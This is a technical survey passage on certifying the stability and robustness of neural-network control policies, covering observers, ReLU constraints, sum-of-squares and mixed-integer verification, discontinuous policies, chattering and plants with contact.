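On a linear plant such as x⁺ = 0.5x + u, with measurement y = x + v, a policy that acts directly on y must have a slope between −0.5 and 0.5 to satisfy the small-gain condition. The slope can be any size without destabilising the loop if the network instead acts on y − x̂, where x̂ comes from an observer that runs a copy of the model, x̂⁺ = 0.5x̂ + u. The action enters both equations equally and cancels from their difference, so x̂ converges to x whatever the network does, and y − x̂ then contains only the sensor error v. A Lipschitz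 limit is still useful against attacks, because a network with slope 10 keeps the loop stable but can turn a sensor error of 0.1 into a deviation of 2 in x.

For nonlinear plants, the action need not cancel. The paper's counterexample is

x⁺ = 0.5|x| + u + w, x̂⁺ = 0.5|x̂| + u, u = min(2.5 − 5(x − x̂), 0).

Under a constant disturbance w = 2 on the plant, the state settles at about −1.4 from one starting point and cycles endlessly through about −9.3, 6.3 and −0.9 from another. The state stays bounded, but the loop is no longer contracting. A sensor error alone would not have this effect in this example, because the observer does not use the measurement and its estimation error still fades.

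*React to Surprises* proves a weaker property for the general nonlinear case. Two runs with the same known inputs approach each other until their distance is at most a constant times the largest unknown disturbance, which includes sensor error. This bound is enough to compare an attacked run with one that has no disturbances, but it is less useful if strong wind affects both runs, because it then depends on the wind as well as the attack. The theorem also assumes that the observer's model matches the plant exactly. For an uncertain model, the paper returns to a gain condition like the one above.

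In *Learning Over Contracting and Lipschitz Closed-Loops for Partially-Observed Nonlinear Systems (Extended Version)*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2023) had already attacked the measurements of policies with this structure, using simulations of a magnetically suspended ball and a pendulum on a rotating arm. They called an attack critical if it shifted the ball's average position by more than 1 centimetre or the pendulum's average angle by more than 30 degrees. A tighter Lipschitz limit worsened performance without attacks but made the policies more robust to them. The paper proves contraction only for known inputs, so the proof does not cover these attacks, although the states remain bounded under any bounded disturbance.

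Another approach is to certify the state estimate before the policy uses it. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers* (2026) uses α,β-CROWN to bound the long-run error of a neural observer. One test adds noise of 1 per cent of the peak output to an oscillator's measurements, and the estimation error stays below the certified limit in the run shown. A policy that acts on such an estimate would have a sensor error with a known amplitude bound, as the bound k|δ|/(1 − k) requires. But the paper covers only observers for systems without a control input and leaves controlled systems to future work.

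## Policies with kinks and jumps

The Lipschitz bounds in the last section exclude the best swing-up policy for Barbara and colleagues' pendulum, which reverses the motor at full torque. Engineers call such a policy non-smooth, but they use the word for three quite different things:

- *Kinks.* The action changes continuously with the state, but its slope changes abruptly. A network of ReLU neurons has kinks, and so does a motor that reaches its torque limit.
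- *Jumps.* The action itself changes abruptly, for example when a policy can only push left or push right.
- *Contact.* The plant is non-smooth, whatever the policy does. A robot's hand touches an object, or a box sticks to the floor.

Kinks in a policy hardly affect the proofs. A jump can be harmless or can make it impossible to certify convergence, depending on the jump's direction. Physical contact follows the same equations as a ReLU neuron, so one method can handle both.

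### Slopes at a kink

A Lipschitz function has a gradient at almost every point. At the remaining points, one can use its *generalised gradient*, the set of limits of nearby gradients and all weighted averages of those limits. A ReLU has slope 0 to the left of zero and slope 1 to the right, so its generalised gradient at zero is the interval from 0 to 1.

The mean value theorem still holds in this setting. The difference between a function's values at two points equals the distance between the points times a slope from the generalised gradient at some point between them. Jin and Lavaei's proof needs only this theorem to turn bounds on partial derivatives into quadratic constraints, so their certificate also covers ReLU policies.

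Computed gradients can be wrong at a kink. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. Most machine learning software sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0, and therefore computes a slope of 0 for this function at x = 0. Adding the slope bounds of the two neurons gives a range from 0 to 2, which is loose but contains the true slope. The error matters at the equilibrium, where engineers usually linearise a policy, because all the neurons in a ReLU network without biases are exactly at their kinks there.

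### What a ReLU neuron obeys beyond its slope limits

Let v be a neuron's input, w = max(v, 0) its output, and r = w − v. Then

w ≥ 0, r ≥ 0 and wr = 0.

A general activation function with slopes between 0 and 1 satisfies only −wr ≥ 0. For a ReLU, −wr = 0, so the multiplier on this constraint can have either sign. A ReLU's w and r are also never negative, so the product of any two of them is non-negative, even if they belong to different neurons.

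These products rule out the case that weakened Yin and colleagues' sector bounds, in which two identical neurons give different outputs. If two ReLU neurons have the same input, then w₁ − w₂ = r₁ − r₂, and so

(w₁ − w₂)² = (w₁ − w₂)(r₁ − r₂) = −w₁r₂ − w₂r₁ ≤ 0.

The outputs must therefore be equal. (Slope limits that compare pairs of neurons lead to the same conclusion.)

In *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU*, Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2026) extend the products to signals at different times. A neuron's output now and another neuron's r three steps ago are both non-negative, so their product is too. A filter stores the last N inputs and outputs, and every product gets its own multiplier. The resulting IQC is hard, so it can be used in a dissipation proof. Vahedi Noori and colleagues derive a matrix inequality that proves stability and bounds the L2 gain.

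The test case is a recurrent network with two neurons. The disturbance enters at the neurons' inputs, and the output is that of the first neuron. The table shows the gains the method could certify. "Blocks" means that the proof divides the steps into groups of N + 1 and links only steps within the same group.

| Constraints | N = 0 | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, with filter | 4.02 | 1.55 | 1.30 | 1.14 |
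| ReLU, in blocks | 4.02 | 3.76 | 3.41 | 2.36 |
| Slope limits only, with filter | 14.2 | 1.79 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| Slope limits only, in blocks | 14.2 | 8.91 | 6.47 | 3.31 |

The true gain is at least 1, because a positive pulse at the first neuron's input passes unchanged to its output, so the bound of 1.14 is at most 14 per cent too high. In theory a longer filter cannot worsen the bound, but it makes the problem larger. For N = 3, the filter adds 12 stored values to the 4 states of this example, and the computation takes 1.3 seconds instead of 0.5.

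The gain bounds the effect of finite-energy disturbances. The model has no biases, which is a restriction because w and r are non-negative only when measured from the kink. If the equilibrium lies elsewhere, deviations from it can be negative, and only the slope limits still apply directly.

### Exact descriptions of the whole network

The conditions w ≥ 0, w ≥ v and w(w − v) = 0 describe a ReLU with input v and output w exactly, since only w = max(0, v) satisfies all three. Korda (2022), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, uses them in place of looser constraints. A motor's torque limit has a similar description with one extra variable, but no finite set of polynomial conditions defines the hyperbolic tangent.

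Korda's certificate is a polynomial V in the state, the action and the outputs of the hidden neurons. It must satisfy V ≥ 0 and

V(next step) − V(this step) ≤ −|x|²

wherever the plant's equations and the neurons' conditions hold. Since the neurons' outputs change their formula at each kink, V can be a different polynomial of the state on each piece of the policy, and nobody has to list the pieces. The search uses *sum-of-squares* programming. To show that a polynomial F is non-negative wherever g ≥ 0 and h = 0, it looks for an identity

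F = σ₀ + σ₁g + ph,

where σ₀ and σ₁ are sums of squares and p is any polynomial. This is the S-procedure with polynomials as multipliers, and for polynomials of a fixed degree it is a semidefinite program.

Higher degrees make the test more powerful, but no rule can say in advance which degree is enough. Korda proves that no algorithm can decide, for every linear plant and every ReLU network, whether the loop converges from all starting states and stays close to the equilibrium when it starts close. The proof uses the identity

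sat(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1,

where sat limits its input to the range from −1 to 1. With it, ReLU networks can reproduce linear systems with saturation, and earlier work had shown that the stability of those systems is undecidable.

In practice the test did much better than this result suggests, certifying every stable loop in a set of randomly generated examples. Solving took 59 seconds for 10 states and 500 neurons, and 16 seconds for 10 states and 30 layers of 20 neurons. These times exclude preparing the problem, which took more than two hours in the largest cases. But the linear plants were all stable without control and the networks had random weights, so the experiments don't show how often the test succeeds when a trained policy has to stabilise the plant.

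The method can also include a disturbance bounded by polynomial inequalities, which may involve the state and action. These inequalities can describe both amplitude-bounded and state-proportional disturbances. A modified decrease condition then gives an L2 gain or input-to-state stability, though Korda's experiments cover only loops without disturbances.

#### Searching the pieces with integer variables

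A ReLU network divides the state space into pieces and is *affine* (linear plus a constant) on each. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) avoids listing the pieces by giving each neuron a variable that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not. For a given V, a mixed-integer solver searches a bounded region for the state at which V rises most. This problem is finite, so the undecidability of global stability does not apply to it.

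A learner proposes V = xᵀPx. Each counterexample from the solver rules out some of the remaining matrices P, and the learner picks its next proposal near the centre of those left. If the set of valid matrices contains a ball of radius ε, the search ends within O(n³/ε²) rounds for n states. Chen and colleagues also try a piecewise-quadratic V, a quadratic function of the current and next states.

They tested both on an unstable linear plant and on a pendulum that can touch an elastic wall. The table shows the width of the largest search region that worked, as a fraction of the width of a reference region. The reference region comes from the controller that the network imitates.

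| Plant | Lyapunov function | Search region | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable linear plant, 30 neurons | Quadratic | 89% | 10 s |
| Unstable linear plant, 30 neurons | Piecewise quadratic | 100% | 51 s |
| Pendulum with wall, 40 neurons | Quadratic | 81% | 10 s |
| Pendulum with wall, 40 neurons | Piecewise quadratic | 100% | 124 s |

The solver has to leave out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, but stability there is easy to check if the neighbourhood lies within a single piece. The loop is then exactly linear in that neighbourhood, and its eigenvalues determine whether it is stable. This check would not work for a ReLU network without biases, because all its pieces meet at the equilibrium.

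For a linear plant, integer variables can also describe a final layer that projects the network's action onto an allowed set. With such a layer, the unstable plant provably converges from the whole reference region. The method applies only when the pieces agree where they meet, so it covers kinks but not jumps. It also does not model disturbances.

### The same jump in two directions

Let the policy in the scalar example jump at the equilibrium:

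x' = −x + c·sign(x) + d,

where sign(x) is 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x.

For c = 0.5 and no disturbance, the state settles at 0.5 or −0.5 from every starting point except zero. No finite L2 gain exists, because even a tiny disturbance moves the state off zero, and it then settles at a distance of 0.5 and stays there. However, if |d| never exceeds D, the state remains bounded and |x| ends up at most 0.5 + D.

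For c = −0.5 and V = x²,

V' = −2x² − |x| + 2xd ≤ −x² + d²,

so the L2 gain is at most 1. Without a disturbance, a state that starts at 1 reaches zero after about 1.1 seconds and stays there. It even stays there under a constant push of up to 0.5, because the policy can cancel the push completely. No policy with a finite slope can do this.

Both policies jump by the same amount, but stability depends on which slope limit fails. Across a short interval of length s around zero, the policy's slope is 2c/s, whose magnitude grows without bound as s shrinks. This plant needs an upper slope limit below 1. The policy with c = 0.5 has no finite upper limit, while the policy with c = −0.5 meets the requirement because its upper limit is 0, even though it has no finite lower limit.

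A one-sided sector bound is therefore enough. Dividing the sector condition (p − αx)(βx − p) ≥ 0 by −α and letting α go to minus infinity gives x(βx − p) ≥ 0. With β = 0 this becomes −xp ≥ 0, and the S-procedure applies as usual.

Smoothing the jump makes no difference. The smooth policy 0.5 tanh(10x) has a slope of 5 at zero, and the state again settles close to 0.5 or −0.5. The policy −0.5 tanh(10x) is just as steep but gives a stable loop.

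The direction of the jump also matters when an attacker perturbs the sensor. Suppose c = −0.5 and the policy receives x + δ instead of x. If an attacked run is more than |δ| above a clean run, its reading is also higher, so its action is the same or lower and the two runs move closer together. The attacked run ends up within |δ| of the clean one, even though the policy has no finite Lipschitz constant. This argument relies on a single state whose decay the policy can only speed up, so it does not carry over directly to plants with more states.

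### What happens exactly at the jump

For c = −0.5 and a constant push of 0.3, the state should stay at zero, but neither action holds it there, because the state moves at a rate of −0.2 under one and 0.8 under the other. Aleksei Filippov's definition of a solution allows any mixture of the actions on the two sides of the jump, so at x = 0 the action can be any number between −0.5 and 0.5. An action of −0.3 cancels the push and holds the state still. This value is the average action under very fast switching.

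Solutions in this sense need not be unique. For c = 0.5 and no disturbance, a state at zero can stay there for any length of time and then leave in either direction. This loop is not well-posed, so Megretski and Rantzer's theorem does not apply. For c = −0.5, the upper slope limit makes any two runs with the same disturbance move closer together, so the solution is unique.

A Lyapunov proof must cover all the mixtures. If V is smooth this takes no extra work, because V' depends linearly on the rate of change of the state. If V falls for the actions on both sides, it falls for every mixture. If V has a kink along the jump, the argument fails. Suppose that near some state

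V = x₁ + 2|x₂|,

and the state moves in the direction (1, −1) where x₂ is positive and (1, 1) where x₂ is negative. On both sides V falls at a rate of 1. But the state soon reaches the line x₂ = 0 and slides along it in the direction (1, 0), so V rises at a rate of 1. A piecewise-quadratic V can have this problem with a policy that jumps, and needs an extra check along the line of the jump.

### Chattering

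A computer can't switch infinitely fast. Suppose it reads the state every 0.1 seconds and holds the action −0.5 sign(x) until the next reading. Close to zero, each action carries the state past zero. Without a disturbance, the state ends up alternating between about 0.025 and −0.025 forever while the actuator keeps reversing at full strength, which engineers call *chattering*.

Shorter intervals make the oscillation smaller but don't remove it. The deviation therefore has infinite energy, and the sampled loop has no finite L2 gain, although the continuous loop has a gain of 1. The IQC for sampling described earlier limits the error in the reading, but it does not help here because even a tiny error near the jump can reverse the action.

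If the policy can also do nothing, it can avoid chattering on this plant. If it does nothing when |x| ≤ 0.05, the state enters this band and then decays to zero by itself. On an unstable plant, the state would drift out of the band and the policy would have to keep pushing it back. A certificate can then show at most that the state stays near the equilibrium.

### Policies that choose from a list of actions

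Many reinforcement learning policies score each action on a fixed list and choose the one with the highest score. Even if the network is smooth, the action jumps wherever the two highest scores are equal. Proofs that need a Lipschitz constant for the policy or the closed loop therefore do not cover these policies. This limitation applies to Jin and Lavaei's certificate, the grid checks of Berkenkamp and colleagues and of Lechner and colleagues, and Long and colleagues' multi-step theorem.

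Other proofs still work, with different requirements.

*Sector bounds* can cover a policy whose output is zero near the equilibrium. Let π(x) = 0.4q(x), where q(x) is x rounded to the nearest whole number. This policy is continuous at the equilibrium and jumps at x = ±0.5, ±1.5 and so on, but |π(x)| never exceeds 0.8|x|. The proof for the scalar plant does not require continuity, so it still gives an L2 gain of at most 5. The plant must be stable without the controller, as with Jin and Lavaei's limits.

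When a policy picks the highest-scoring action from a finite list, branch and bound can treat each action separately. For each action, the verifier shows that the Lyapunov function V decreases at every state where no other action scores higher. States with tied scores belong to more than one case, so the proof holds whichever tied action the policy picks. The number of cases grows with the number of actions, and the proof must exclude a neighbourhood of the equilibrium unless some action keeps the plant at rest there.

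*Polynomial certificates* can describe a choice between two actions with scores s₁ and s₂ using a variable t that satisfies t(1 − t) = 0 and (2t − 1)(s₁ − s₂) ≥ 0, where t = 1 selects the first action and t = 0 the second. Korda assumes a continuous policy only to show that states starting near the equilibrium stay near it. The proof that every trajectory converges does not need continuity, but the decrease condition again requires an action that holds the plant at rest.

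*Lyapunov conditions on actions*, such as Donti and colleagues', need a different final step, because projection would produce actions not on the list. The policy can instead choose the highest-scoring action that satisfies the condition. The list may contain no such action far from the equilibrium, as with an actuator of limited strength.

Chow and colleagues' safe policies and Kumar and colleagues' smoothing also allow discrete actions, but neither method proves stability.

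### Plants with contact

Contact between two rigid or elastic bodies follows a simple rule. Let λ be the contact force and s the gap between the bodies, with a suitable correction if they are soft. Then

λ ≥ 0, s ≥ 0 and λs = 0.

The bodies can push but not pull, and they push only when they touch. These are the conditions that w and r satisfy for a ReLU neuron. Aydinoglu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Stability Analysis of Complementarity Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, use this to combine the plant's contacts and the policy's neurons in one *linear complementarity system*:

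x⁺ = Ax + Dλ + z, with s = Ex + Fλ + c,

where λ now contains every contact force and every neuron's output. The constants z and c can include the network's biases.

The Lyapunov function is quadratic in x and λ together. As the forces and neurons switch on and off, it becomes a different quadratic function of x on each piece. The S-procedure uses products of the non-negative quantities to turn the search for this function into three matrix inequalities.

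The policies in the four examples are ReLU networks with 20 neurons that imitate an optimal controller. In the first three, the control action is the sum of the network's output and a linear controller's output.

| Plant | Solving time | Certified result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear plant with two states, no contact | 1.1 s | Exponential convergence |
| Cart and pole between two soft walls | 1.7 s | Exponential convergence from every state |
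| Box on a surface with friction | 1.6 s | Convergence to a set around the target |
| Five carts that push each other through soft springs | 2.1 s | Convergence to a set around the target |

In the cart example, the printed discrete-time matrices give the wall forces the opposite sign from the equations of motion, so a wall would push the pole further into the wall. If the computation used these matrices, the resulting certificate does not apply to the plant described.

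The box can't converge exactly to the target, because friction holds it still whenever the applied force is below about 0.98 newtons. Like the stabilising jump in the scalar example, friction brings the speed to zero in finite time, but the box can stop at the wrong position. The proof therefore excludes states within about 0.77 of the target.

For the five carts, no ordinary quadratic function satisfied the matrix conditions, so the piecewise function was necessary for this method.

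Memory limits the size of the network. With 60 neurons the computation took 195 seconds. With 100 neurons it needed a computer with 16 GB of memory and took 23 minutes, and 140 neurons were too many. Korda's method handled larger networks, probably in part because it used fewer multipliers. Aydinoglu and colleagues allow one multiplier for every pair of constraints, so the number of multipliers grows with the square of the number of neurons and contacts.

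#### Forces that the equations do not determine

Friction can leave the individual contact forces undetermined even when the motion is unique. If only the sum of two forces affects the motion, their individual values can jump at any moment without changing it. Aydinoglu, Sieg and colleagues (2020) show in *Stabilization of Complementarity Systems via Contact-Aware Controllers* that a Lyapunov function V that changes with these jumps can't decrease along every solution, because if one jump lowers V, the reverse jump raises it. They therefore let V depend only on combinations of forces that the state determines, and give an algorithm that finds these combinations.

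Their controllers also react to measured contact forces, which can make the equations unsolvable. Suppose the gap is x + u + λ and the controller responds with u = −λ. The gap is then x, so no force satisfies the contact rule when x is negative, and every non-negative force does when x = 0. A short delay between measurement and action removes the problem. A learned policy that uses touch sensors would need the same precaution.

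These controllers were computed by optimisation rather than learned, but the team tested the approach on a real cart and pole between soft walls. The theory assumes that the state never jumps, so it excludes hard collisions, which change a velocity almost instantly. Including them would require a further inequality showing that V does not rise at impact. The contraction condition that Zinage and colleagues used for a four-legged robot has a similar gap, because it needs the derivative of the plant's equations, which does not exist in a model with rigid ground at the moment a foot lands.

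The constraints of Vahedi Noori and colleagues could also improve proofs for plants with contact. A contact force at one time and a gap at another are both non-negative, so their product is too, as it is for neurons. The paper applies these products across time only to neural networks, but the same filter would work for contact forces. None of the contact certificates described here includes an outside disturbance, so a proof that covers a push on the box or the carts would need a storage function in place of V.
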